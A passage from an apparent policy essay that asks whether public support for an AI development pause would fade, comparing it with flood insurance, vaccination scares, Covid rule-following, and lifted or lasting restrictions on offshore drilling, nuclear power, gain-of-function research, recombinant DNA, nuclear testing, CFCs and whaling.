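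Flood insurance ends after one year unless the household pays again, so people can lose it by doing nothing. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues propose contracts of three, five or ten years that stay with the house when its owner moves. A pause law with no expiry date would likewise stay in force if no one acted, unlike one that needed regular renewal.

### The price of a house near the river

House prices are another measure of how worried people are, because buyers who fear floods should pay less for a house on a floodplain than for a similar one on higher ground. Atreya (2013), in *Flood Risk, Homeowner's Flood Risk Perception and Insurance*, studied Dougherty County in Georgia, where a tropical storm in July 1994 caused the Flint River to flood 4,200 homes. She published this part of the work with Susana Ferreira and Warren Kriesel the same year.

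She used 8,042 house sales from 1985 to 2004. To isolate the flood's effect, she compared the change in prices on the floodplain with the change elsewhere in the county over the same period, so that a general slump in the housing market would not be mistaken for fear of flooding. She also adjusted for each house's size, age and location, and for the effect of neighbouring houses on each other's prices.

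In her main estimates, buyers paid about 9% less for a house in the zone with a 1% yearly chance of flooding before the flood, and 32% less immediately after it, or about $27,000 on an average house. In the simplest version of her model, the discount returned to 9% after about six years and vanished after about eight. In other versions, the discount was between 25% and 44% just after the flood and vanished four to nine years later.

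Atreya did not know which houses in this analysis had been damaged, so some of the discount may reflect that. Buyers would pay less for a damaged house, and prices would recover as owners made repairs. In a separate analysis of the city of Albany, she used a map of the flooded area and found a substantially larger discount there than in parts of the floodplain that had stayed dry. She attributes this partly to losses that insurance does not cover and partly to people responding more strongly to what they have seen. But the number of flood insurance policies in the county also jumped after 1994 and then gradually fell, which repairs wouldn't explain.

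The study covers one county and one flood, so its estimates of timing are much less reliable than Gallagher's. A house is usually the largest purchase a family makes, yet buyers seem to have stopped asking for a discount within a decade. That makes it harder to argue that people in the laboratory neglected rare disasters only because they had 64 cents at stake. House buyers are often newcomers, though, so turnover could explain this result too.

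### Voters reward relief but not preparedness

Insurance and house purchases are private decisions, whereas a pause would depend on politics. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined data on natural disasters, federal spending and election results in the United States. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for preparedness spending before one.

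Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness nevertheless prevented about $15 of future damage. Even a tenth of that would have exceeded the cost. They conclude that the voters' behaviour gives politicians a reason to spend too little on prevention. Federal spending fits this conclusion. According to the political scientist Michael Bechtel in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), 3% of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010 went to preparedness and 97% to relief.

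A legislator who supports an AI pause may gain nothing from it at the next election, but these results don't suggest that voters would punish her for it. They do suggest that she would have little electoral benefit to weigh against other pressures, such as donors or a falling stock market. Preparedness spending is a small part of a national budget, and a pause would probably cost far more.

Election results don't show why voters ignored preparedness. They may have thought it was wasteful, or they may never have heard of it. Bechtel and his co-author asked people directly about such spending, and their results favour the second explanation. As Route Fifty describes the findings, people held back because they lacked information about the advantages of preparedness over relief, not because they lacked personal experience of disasters.

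An AI accident might not restore support for a pause. Floods lead households to buy more insurance, which pays the household that buys it. But living through a disaster doesn't seem to make people more willing to fund preparedness, which protects everyone whether or not they supported it. After an AI accident, people might likewise want compensation, better security for their own bank accounts or a law against the product involved, without becoming more supportive of a general halt to training.

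### Whooping cough in Britain: prevention that worked

Vaccination is a closer parallel to a pause than flood insurance is, because vaccination prevents the disease that people would otherwise see, while insurance does not prevent floods.

Britain began vaccinating children against whooping cough nationally in 1957. Before then, doctors reported more than 100,000 cases in a typical year. By the early 1970s, about 80% of children were vaccinated and doctors reported only a few thousand cases a year. In 1974 three doctors at a London children's hospital described 36 children who had developed neurological illness that the doctors thought the vaccine had caused. Television and newspapers covered the story, and parents who believed the vaccine had injured their children campaigned for compensation. Within a few years only about 30% of children were receiving the vaccine.

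Epidemics followed in 1977–79 and 1981–83, the first with more than 100,000 reported cases. Vaccination then recovered slowly and did not pass its old level until about 1990. By then the evidence against the vaccine looked much weaker. A national study estimated in 1981 that permanent damage might follow one injection in 310,000, and in 1988 a High Court judge ruled that the claimants had not proved that the vaccine could cause permanent brain damage.

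Some of this looks like the preparedness paradox. Few young parents in 1974 had seen a child with severe whooping cough. Gordon Stewart, a University of Glasgow professor, argued that deaths had been falling long before the vaccine and that its protection did not justify its risks. He was right about the earlier fall in deaths, and the decline in cases after 1957 could not by itself prove that the vaccine was responsible. The epidemics added evidence that it was, because they showed what happened to cases when fewer children were vaccinated.

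But fading memories can't be the whole explanation. Diphtheria had become even rarer than whooping cough, and parents had just as little experience of it, yet vaccination against diphtheria held up much better. The difference was that the whooping-cough vaccine had identifiable victims. Most parents had accepted it for almost two decades while rarely seeing the disease, and they stopped when those victims became known.

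For an AI pause, this suggests that fading attention might weaken support only a little on its own, but a great deal when combined with a visible loss. The pause could last for years without much notice and then lose support quickly over a story about a patient who died waiting for a drug. That story would probably have less force than the one about the vaccine, because people tend to judge causing harm more severely than failing to prevent it. Parents feared that an injection would injure a healthy child, whereas the patient would have been ill even without the pause.

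Disagreement among experts also mattered. Parents heard one professor recommend the vaccine and another advise against it, and some family doctors were unsure. AI researchers already disagree in public about catastrophic risk, so a campaign to end a pause would easily find credentialed supporters.

A lifted AI pause could be harder to restore than vaccination was. Whooping cough returned within about three years of the fall in vaccination, in an epidemic that killed some children and then subsided, so parents and doctors could see their mistake and correct it. If a country lifted an AI pause, nothing might go wrong for several years, and the decision would seem right. If the first clear sign of danger was a catastrophe on the scale that supporters of a pause fear, it would come too late to restore the pause.

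### Obeying the rules during Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic tested whether people keep following burdensome rules for months. In October 2020 the World Health Organization's European office warned of "pandemic fatigue", a gradual loss of motivation to follow protective advice. In a 2021 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Anna Petherick and colleagues looked for this fatigue between March and December 2020, using surveys from 14 countries and data on people's movements from many more.

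The researchers found that people wore masks more and more as the year went on but kept their distance from others less and less. The decline in distancing slowed with time and partly reversed in the later months. The researchers' explanation was that wearing a mask is a small burden and becomes a habit, while avoiding other people is a large burden and gets harder to bear.

In January 2021, the British social psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury attacked the idea of pandemic fatigue in the *British Medical Journal*. They argued that the great majority of people in Britain were still obeying the rules, including many who were suffering financially or psychologically. The main exception was self-isolation, which many people with symptoms failed to do. Reicher and Drury blamed this on a lack of money and practical support, since people who lose wages by staying at home may break the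 rule however motivated they are.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because obedience can be high and falling at the same time. Reicher and Drury mostly described its level in one country, while Petherick and colleagues described how it changed in many. Both relied heavily on people's reports of their own behaviour, which probably overstate how well they followed the rules, though the movement data don't have that problem.

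Reicher and Drury also thought the talk of fatigue was harmful. News reports of people breaking rules make it seem normal to break them, even if most people don't. British officials had mentioned fatigue in March 2020, when they explained why they were not yet imposing strict measures. Similarly, if commentators and legislators kept predicting that the public would tire of an AI pause, they might prepare to abandon it before the public had changed its mind.

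Most people would not have to change what they do under a pause that left existing models in use, so for them it would be more like wearing a mask than avoiding their friends. The people whose compliance mattered would be the staff and leaders of a few AI companies, and for them the rule would be a daily burden. The Covid-19 evidence suggests that most of the strain would be there. Reicher and Drury's point about support applies to them too. A company that would go bankrupt during a pause has a strong reason to cheat or lobby against it, even if its leaders believe in the danger, and a government could weaken that incentive with financial support.

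### Decay times compared

| Behaviour | Change at its largest | How long it took to fade | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flood insurance in flooded American communities | 9% more policies | Back to the starting level after about nine years | Gallagher |
| Flood insurance in dry communities in the same television market | About 3% more policies | About six years | Gallagher |
| Keeping a new flood insurance policy | Not applicable | Half lapsed within two to four years | Michel-Kerjan and colleagues |
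| Discount on floodplain houses in one Georgia county | 25% to 44% | Gone after four to nine years | Atreya |
| Whooping-cough vaccination in Britain | From about 80% of children to about 30% | Fell within about four years, recovered by about 1990 | National uptake figures |
| Keeping a distance from others during Covid-19 | Varied by country | Fell over several months of 2020, then partly recovered | Petherick and colleagues |

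The times in the table measure different things. Gallagher's nine years is how long it took for an effect to become too small to detect, and much of the effect had disappeared long before then. The two to four years for insurance policies is how long it took for half the customers to leave. The fall in vaccination followed a specific scare, so it shows how fast support can collapse after an event like that but not how fast it ordinarily fades.

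Even allowing for those differences, the table gives little support to the idea that concern disappears within months. The behaviours that disasters prompted mostly faded over several years. A pause of one or two years might therefore end before its supporters lost much interest, but a ten-year pause would outlast all the flood effects.

### Why an AI pause may fade at a different rate

Of the counties Gallagher studied, 92% had at least one major flood in 18 years, and the median county had three. People who live by a river know what a flood looks like, and before long another one reminds them. Nobody has experienced a catastrophe from advanced AI, and a pause is meant to prevent one. Without that experience, concern about AI might fall further than concern about floods does. But it might also last longer, because floods kill relatively few people in rich countries, and many people find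 the prospect of human extinction more frightening than flood damage.

Flood insurance and a pause also differ in what people give up. A flood insurance premium stays roughly the same from year to year, so a household that cancels usually does so because its view of the risk or its budget has changed. Under a pause, the forgone benefits might grow. If they do, support for a pause would fall at least as fast as flood insurance coverage does, though perhaps only among people who notice those benefits.

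The largest difference from an AI pause is that almost all of these decisions were private. A household that cancels its insurance is uninsured immediately, so the number of insured households falls gradually as people lose interest. A pause stays in force when individual citizens lose interest, until a legislature, a president or a company's board ends it for everyone. Opinion on nuclear power and oil drilling after accidents is closer to the AI case in this respect, because it concerns a choice that a whole country makes.

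The flood studies also contain almost no evidence about elites. Nobody in them had to decide on behalf of others, answer to donors or justify a policy to a parliamentary committee after a decade without a disaster. Healy and Malhotra's results bear on politicians' incentives, but they measured voters' behavior. An official who works on AI risk every day would have more reminders of the danger than a homeowner who thinks about floods once a year, when the insurance renewal notice arrives. But after an election, she might be replaced by someone who had never thought about AI risk.

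## Case histories of restrictions that were lifted

Governments, and in one case a group of scientists, have lifted restrictions on risky technologies for several reasons. Sometimes concern about the danger fades, or a price shock makes people badly want the benefit they gave up. In other cases a rival resumes first, the authorities decide that their conditions for resuming have been met, or a new government has other priorities. Only fading concern and price shocks support the idea that a restriction reduces its own support, because the other causes can end a restriction that most people still want.

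Cases like these can show how restrictions end but not how often. Lifted moratoria are also easier to recall than those still in force, because a repeal makes news and a continuing ban does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments lifted 30 of 100 moratoria early, and that a well-read person could recall 60% of those but only 20% of the other 70. She would recall 18 that were lifted early and 14 that held, and wrongly conclude that most moratoria are lifted early.

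### The American offshore drilling ban, 1981 to 2008

In 1969 an oil well off Santa Barbara, California, blew out and fouled the beaches. When the Reagan administration set out to lease much more of the coast to oil companies in 1981, Congress forbade the Interior Department to spend money on leasing off part of California. The ban was a line in the department's annual budget, so Congress had to pass it again every year. Hagerty (2010) reports in *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development* that the ban covered 8 million acres in 1986–88 and 84 million in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. President George H. W. Bush added an executive ban in 1990, which President Clinton extended to 2012.

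For most of that time, opinion moved in the ban's favour. *Support for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling among the California Public* (Smith, 2003) compared eleven statewide polls and found that the share of Californians who wanted more drilling along their coast fell from 57% in 1980 to 20% in 1998. Support dropped sharply in July 1989, four months after the Exxon Valdez spill, and had partly recovered by the following summer, apparently because alarm about the spill had faded. But the long decline followed the inflation-adjusted price of petrol, which fell to a historic low in 1998. When petrol became expensive again, support rose to 45% by May 2001.

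Smith's polls were too few and too unevenly spaced to test the link statistically, but the differences between income groups fit it. Support rose by 38 percentage points among people earning less than $20,000 a year, who felt the price of petrol most, and by 18 to 24 points in other income groups. Politicians' positions also mattered. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush called for drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge and Al Gore opposed it. Support for drilling off California rose from 30% to 72% among strong Republicans and from 13% to 21% among strong Democrats.

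The same thing happened across the country in 2008, when petrol reached a record $4.11 a gallon. In February, 35% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that finding more energy was a higher priority than conservation and regulation. By late June it was 47%. The share rose most among the people who had been least keen on drilling, from 22% to 45% among liberals and from 26% to 51% among people under 30. Gallup's *Majority of Americans Support Drilling in Off-Limits Areas* put support for drilling in closed coastal and wilderness areas at 57% in May, but Gallup had never asked the question before, so it could not tell how much support had changed.

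People wanted cheaper petrol, but the ban was probably not keeping prices high. The government's Energy Information Administration had projected in 2007 that opening the closed waters would have no significant effect on production or prices before 2030. People can evidently turn against a restriction because they want a benefit that lifting it wouldn't bring.

The ban's design strongly affected how it ended. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf*, President George W. Bush said in June 2008 that he would lift the executive ban only after Congress lifted its own, but he lifted it first, in July. A House subcommittee rejected an explicit repeal of the congressional ban by nine votes to six, but the ban lapsed when Congress left it out of a stopgap budget passed on September 30. Most of the eastern Gulf of Mexico stayed closed because a separate law had shut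 it until 2022. The price shock ended the ban that needed yearly renewal but not the one with a long fixed term. Still, Congress had renewed the annual ban for more than 25 years, so a ban that needs yearly renewal can last a long time.

NRDC's *End of an Era* (2008) blamed the price of petrol and a lobbying drive by oil companies that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But the companies had wanted the ban lifted since the 1980s, so their wishes don't explain why it ended in 2008. Hagerty adds that new technology had opened up deeper waters and that supporters of drilling warned about falling behind other countries. None of these explains the timing as well as the price does. The price shock lasted a few months, and by March 2009 petrol cost less than half its peak price, yet Congress passed a full-year budget without restoring the ban, and President Obama signed it.

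President Obama closed some waters to drilling again in 2016, and the Trump administration moved to open nearly all of them. Gallup's *In the News* reports that 59% of Americans had recently prioritized protecting the environment over producing traditional energy, while 34% prioritized production. This time, a change of government was enough to prompt the reversal, without a price shock or any sign that the public had lost interest.

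### The deepwater moratorium of 2010

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and started the largest offshore spill in American history. The Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling in May. A federal court threw the order out, and the department issued a new one in July. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts moratorium on deep-water drilling in Gulf of Mexico* (2010), the moratorium stopped about 36 rigs from exploring new reservoirs in water deeper than 500 feet, while existing wells kept producing. In that respect the moratorium resembled a halt on AI training that leaves existing models in use.

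Public support for more offshore drilling fell and recovered quickly around the Gulf oil spill. The Pew Research Center's *Offshore Drilling Support One Year after Gulf Oil Spill* (2011) reports that support fell from 63% in February 2010 to 44% in June, then rose to 57% by March 2011, regaining two thirds of the loss in nine months. A year later it reached 65%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poll* (2012). Flood insurance coverage takes much longer, about nine years, to return to its old level, but unlike buying insurance, changing a poll answer costs nothing.

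Gallup's *U.S. Oil Drilling Gains Favor With Americans* (2011) gives two explanations for the recovery in support for drilling, that the spill had left the news and that turmoil in the Middle East had raised the price of oil. In monthly averages of several pollsters' results, opposition to drilling jumped in April and May 2010 and had fallen most of the way back by August. Petrol prices barely moved that summer, so the early recovery looks like fading attention, helped by the capping of the well in July. The further rise in support in 2011 and 2012 may owe more to petrol prices.

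YouGov's *One Year After the BP Oil Spill, Americans Are Ready to Drill* (2011) found that, a year after the explosion, 64% of Americans saw it as something that would not happen often. It seems that most people can witness a disaster and still see it as a rare event. They could see an AI accident the same way if it had an unusual cause.

The visible loss in 2010 was jobs, and it was visible mainly where jobs were at risk. *Context and Place Effects in Environmental Public Opinion* followed a panel of Americans before and after the spill. Opposition to drilling rose overall, from 24% in 2008 to 35% in the autumn of 2010. But people in counties whose economies relied on offshore drilling, who had not differed from other Americans in 2008, became a distinct group in favour of it. The threat to the industry seems to have made them aware of their interest in it. Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana,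 acting on the industry's prediction of job losses, held up the appointment of the White House budget director in protest at the moratorium. The losses turned out far smaller than predicted.

The government lifted the moratorium on October 12, seven weeks before it was due to expire. In the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010), Interior Secretary Ken Salazar justified the decision by saying that engineers had permanently sealed the well in September, spill-response equipment was available again, and new safety rules were in force. To drill, a company had to show that it could get containment equipment quickly, and its chief executive had to certify that it had followed every rule.

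Environmental groups instead accused the White House of giving in to political pressure three weeks before the midterm elections (Washington Times, 2010). Investigations into the explosion were still under way, and a $100 million request for more oversight had stalled in Congress. Both explanations could be true, since officials can meet a condition sooner if an election is near. But the slowdown outlasted the moratorium. Regulators did not approve the first new well of the kind it had barred until the end of February 2011, so any concession to the oil industry took effect slowly.

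This case is best classified as one in which the conditions for lifting the moratorium were met and fading concern made the decision easier. The polls still show how short the time for imposing a restriction can be. If the department had needed a vote in Congress to impose the moratorium, it would have been wise to hold that vote by June.

### Nuclear power in Japan after Fukushima

After the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, Japanese operators took their reactors offline for inspection, and local leaders would not agree to restart them. Japan never passed a law against nuclear power, but by May 2012 no reactor was running. Two came back for about a year, and then Japan had no nuclear electricity from September 2013 until August 2015. Reactors had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity before the accident, and the plan had been to reach at least 40% by 2017, according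 to *Nuclear Power in Japan*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body.

Japanese support for nuclear power fell from 62% before the earthquake to 39% a month after it. Support did not recover during the 2010s, which suggests that this fear faded more slowly than fear of floods does. The Asahi Shimbun (2024), a national newspaper, has asked every year since 2013 whether idle reactors should restart. For a decade, about 30% of respondents said yes and between 50% and 60% said no.

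Opinion then flipped. The Asahi's poll of February 2023 found 51% in favour of restarts and 42% against. The Japan Times (2022) reported a similar shift in polls by the Nikkei, which asked whether reactors should restart if their safety could be ensured. Agreement rose from 44% in September 2021 to 53% in March 2022, when power prices were surging and Tokyo had faced warnings of electricity shortages. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* (2023) also names energy costs after Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an influence on the Asahi result. Support has hardly changed since then, at 50% in 2024 and 51% in early 2026, according to the National Herald's *Japan slowly returns to nuclear power 15 years after Fukushima disaster* (2026). Fading fear would have raised support gradually, but these polls look more like a sudden rise.

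Household electricity prices in Japan had already risen by about a quarter between 2010 and 2014, as utilities burned imported fuel to replace nuclear power, but opinion in the Asahi polls did not shift. The second shock may have changed opinion because it was sharper and came with a threat of blackouts. Or people may have already become less afraid over eleven years, and the shock gave them a reason to say so. Polls that ask only whether to restart the reactors can't show which explanation is right.

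Japanese officials moved back toward nuclear power much earlier than the public did. In September 2012 the Democratic Party of Japan government planned to end nuclear power by the end of the 2030s. The Liberal Democratic Party won the election that December and dropped the plan. A new regulator introduced stricter safety standards in 2013, and the first reactor to pass them restarted in August 2015, when most voters were still opposed. The return to nuclear power therefore began with a change of government and a set of conditions that reactors could meet. Energy prices later led a majority of the public to support it, which let the government go further. In December 2022 the government adopted a policy of restarting as many reactors as possible (World Nuclear Association, *Japan operable reactors, share of generation, under construction, CO2 mitigation*, 2025).

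Even so, the return has been slow. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, 15 have restarted. *Japan to restart world's largest nuclear power plant* (Oelofse, 2025) describes street protests in Niigata in December 2025 against the plan to reopen the plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. One of its reactors started up the next month. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants faster restarts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026). Opponents who had lost the argument nationally could still delay individual plants for years, because each plant needed its own approval and, in practice, local consent.

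### Germany kept its restriction through the same shock

Germany was already phasing out nuclear power under a 2002 law when Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. After Fukushima she reversed course, and parliament gave every reactor a closing date, the last at the end of 2022.

The energy shock of 2022 hit Germany harder than Japan because Germany had depended on Russian gas. German opinion also moved toward nuclear power. In August 2022, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that about four in five Germans wanted the last three reactors to run beyond December, and half of that group wanted an extension of years rather than months. The government extended the reactors' operation by three and a half months, and they closed on April 15, 2023. At that time, 59% of Germans thought the closure was wrong and 34% thought it was right.

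The obvious explanation for Germany closing its reactors is that the Green party, which had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement, was in the governing coalition. But closure was also the legal default, so anyone who wanted to keep the reactors had to pass a new law. The owners had spent a decade preparing to close, had not ordered fresh fuel, and said they did not want to continue. The reactors also supplied only about 6% of Germany's electricity by then. In Japan, by contrast, utilities had kept dozens of idle reactors in working order at great expense, which gave them a reason to lobby for restarts.

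An AI pause would look more like Japan's, because developers would keep their chips, data and much of their staff, and could start training again within weeks of a repeal. If a pause moved those people and chips to other work, fewer companies would have a reason to wait for it to end, but an agreed restart would also be slower.

### Funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function experiments make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn which natural changes would be dangerous. In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, and flu researchers voluntarily suspended such work for about a year. In the summer of 2014 American government laboratories had a series of safety lapses. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox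 in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill. In October the White House halted new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, until the government had reviewed the risks and adopted a policy.

These near misses led to more caution, unlike the near misses in most of the hurricane experiments, possibly because the people who reacted were biosecurity specialists who already thought the laboratories were vulnerable. The wider public paid little attention, so there was hardly any public concern to fade, and pollsters do not seem to have asked about the pause.

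The losses, by contrast, fell on identifiable people. The pause stopped 21 projects, and the researchers running them could explain what they had lost. Some said they needed to adapt the MERS virus to mice so they could test treatments. Over three years the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, exempted ten of the projects, five on influenza and five on MERS. As with the AIDS patients, the people who could point to a specific lost benefit won exceptions first.

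In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause. By then a federal advisory board had spent more than a year on the question, outside consultants had written a long study of the risks and benefits, and the health department had set up a panel to review risky proposals before funding them. The pause was meant to last until this work was done, so its conditions had been met. The change of government is a weak alternative explanation, because the Obama White House had issued the guidance for the new policy in its last days in office. A stronger criticism is that the condition was procedural, since the government could meet it by adopting a policy without making the experiments any safer. In its first few years the panel reviewed only three projects, and critics complained that it worked in secret.

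An AI pause that lasts "until a review is complete" could end the same way, on schedule even if no one's fears had eased. If the pause instead lasts until developers can demonstrate control over their systems, the condition is harder to meet, which is why Matthew Barnett worries that such a pause would never end.

Gain-of-function research also shows that a lifted restriction can return. In May 2025, about seven and a half years after the first restriction ended, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern". He also ordered a pause on such funding elsewhere until officials had written a stricter policy, which he asked for within 120 days. The restriction came back because Trump blamed a laboratory for the Covid-19 pandemic. By then about two thirds of Americans believed that the virus had come from a Chinese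 laboratory, although scientists and intelligence agencies still disagreed about its origin.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar, 1974 to 1975

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy it. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter listing the experiments that worried them most, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and asking scientists everywhere to postpone them. The moratorium was voluntary, and there is no well-documented case of anyone breaking it.

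The moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. For some experiments, scientists would have to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The NIH turned these principles into formal guidelines in 1976.

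Public concern peaked after the moratorium was over. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from doing the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research for three months, and later extended the ban. A panel of ordinary residents heard evidence from both sides and recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards, and the council accepted this in early 1977. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

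The benefit became visible even later. Scientists got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and it went on sale in 1982. The NIH repeatedly relaxed its guidelines over the same years.

So the moratorium ended because its conditions were met, before concern could fade or anyone could miss the insulin. The later loosening is a better test of the claim. Fading concern and visible benefits probably both contributed to it, but so did evidence. Laboratories had been doing the experiments for years without an outbreak, and tests showed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. Unlike quiet years under a halt on AI training, those years were good evidence about the danger, because people were actually running the risk.

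The scientists wanted to do these experiments and wrote the conditions themselves, which may be why the moratorium was so well obeyed and so short. In 2008, Berg credited the success partly to most of the researchers having worked for public institutions. He thought such an agreement would come too late once company scientists dominated a field, as they already do in frontier AI.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

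In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. Over the next few years scientists found radioactive strontium from tests in milk and in children's teeth. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its testing in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain finished their own series and stopped at the end of October. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped too. The three countries had no treaty or inspectors, only their own announcements and negotiations in Geneva.

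In late 1959 about three quarters of Americans wanted to extend the moratorium on nuclear testing. By July 1961, before any of the three countries had resumed testing, Americans favoured new US tests by roughly two to one.

This resembles the collapse of support that some people expect from an AI pause, but distrust explains it better than visible lost benefits or fading fear. Only soldiers and weapons designers gained much from testing, so consumers saw no lost benefit, though fear of fallout may have eased as the air cleared. Relations had soured after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in 1960, and the two governments were in a crisis over Berlin. American officials who wanted to resume testing argued that the Soviet Union could be testing secretly underground, and nobody could prove otherwise. A scientific panel told President Kennedy in August 1961 that there was no urgent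 technical need to test.

At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on September 1. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the most powerful man-made explosion ever. A series that large takes months to prepare, so Khrushchev must have decided well before the announcement, while his diplomats were still negotiating a test ban. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet test.

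The American restriction therefore ended with a rival's move. It is less clear why the Soviet one ended. Khrushchev was under pressure from his military, wanted to look strong over Berlin, and cited French tests in the Sahara as a justification. Kennedy's officials were also pressing him to resume testing, so the moratorium might not have lasted much longer anyway. It seems to have been like the pauses in Roussel and colleagues' game that hold only while each side trusts the other. Two years later the three governments signed a treaty banning all but underground tests, which were the hardest for outsiders to detect.

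### How the endings compare

| Restriction | In force | What ended it | Kind of ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American offshore drilling ban | 1981–2008 | Record petrol prices, and a budget that left the ban out | Price shock |
| Deepwater drilling moratorium | May to October 2010 | New safety rules and a sealed well, with an election close | Conditions met |
| Japan's reactor shutdown | From 2011, partly lifted since 2015 | A pro-nuclear government, then high energy prices | Change of government, then price shock |
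| Gain-of-function funding pause | 2014–2017 | A new review policy | Conditions met |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | 1974–1975 | Safety rules agreed at Asilomar | Conditions met |
| Nuclear test moratorium | 1958–1961 | Soviet tests | Rival's move |

Concern faded in some of these cases, most clearly in the summer of 2010, but fading concern was not the main cause of any of the endings. It is also the hardest cause to document because, unlike prices, it isn't recorded in dated figures. It may have contributed more to some of the endings in the table than the record shows.

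The two price shocks are better evidence for the claim, though they fit only part of it. In both countries people had lived with the forgone benefit for a decade or more without much complaint. They came to want it because of events that the restrictions had not caused, which were the rise in petrol to $4 a gallon for the drilling ban and the invasion of Ukraine for the Japanese shutdown. An AI pause could be more exposed to such events than a drilling ban, because drilling is an answer only to expensive energy. Companies could present a better AI model as the answer to a pandemic, a recession or a war without having to show that it would arrive in time, as happened with offshore oil in 2008.

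## Restrictions that lasted, and what kept them in place

Several restrictions have lasted after the alarm that produced them faded. Most governments have accepted limits on ozone-destroying chemicals since 1989 and on commercial whaling since 1986. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and it has barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land since 1973. If support reliably faded in years without a crisis, these restrictions would probably have ended long ago.

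Five things might have kept these restrictions in place. People may have had a substitute for the forbidden good, so they missed it less. They may have been able to watch an indicator of the danger, which kept reminding them of it. The people hurt by the restriction may have been too few or too weak to fight it. The law may have kept the restriction in force unless somebody acted to end it. Or people may have come to see the activity as wrong, a view that can last after the danger has faded.

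If any of these four restrictions lasted without a particular cause, that cause isn't necessary for a restriction to last. To find out whether a cause made a difference, we would have to compare these cases with restrictions that ended. Because all four lasted, we also can't tell from them how often restrictions last.

### Ozone: the danger stayed visible

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, was thinning drastically over Antarctica every spring. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their output of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Later amendments required rich countries to phase out CFCs by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010.

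The CFC phase-out met the kind of attack people expect an AI pause to meet. By 1995 American motorists were paying much more to recharge their cars' air conditioners, and smugglers were bringing CFCs in through Miami. Tom DeLay, the third-ranking Republican in the House of Representatives, called the science debatable and introduced a bill to repeal the American controls, but it did not pass. New cars already came with a different coolant, so the complaints came from owners of older cars, a group that shrank every year.

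The chemical companies had little reason to help DeLay. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had announced in 1988 that it would stop making the gases, and it sold their replacements. A repeal would have hurt sales of those replacements.

The restrictions on CFCs also avoided the preparedness paradox, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years and the ozone hole kept coming back each spring after most factories had stopped making them. Meanwhile, scientists could measure the decline in the gases and detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Inspectors of an AI pause could count chips and look for illegal training runs, but this would show them whether developers were complying, not how dangerous AI was.

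### Whaling: the default outlasted its deadline

Whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the twentieth century, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). The California Coastal Commission's *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal* (2010) describes how public outrage in the 1970s grew into a global campaign. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments set catch limits, voted to set commercial limits at zero from 1986.

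Caron (1995), in *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission*, records that the whaling moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. Changing catch limits takes three quarters of the votes cast, so it passed with one vote to spare. The commission promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider new limits. But Caron points out that the moratorium did not need reapproval to continue, and that removing it would also take three quarters of the votes. If all 89 current members voted, 23 votes against removal would keep it in force.

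The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998) shows how little work it took to keep the zero catch limits in place. The commission had not changed the limits at that year's meeting, so it only replaced the dates in its tables with those of the next season.

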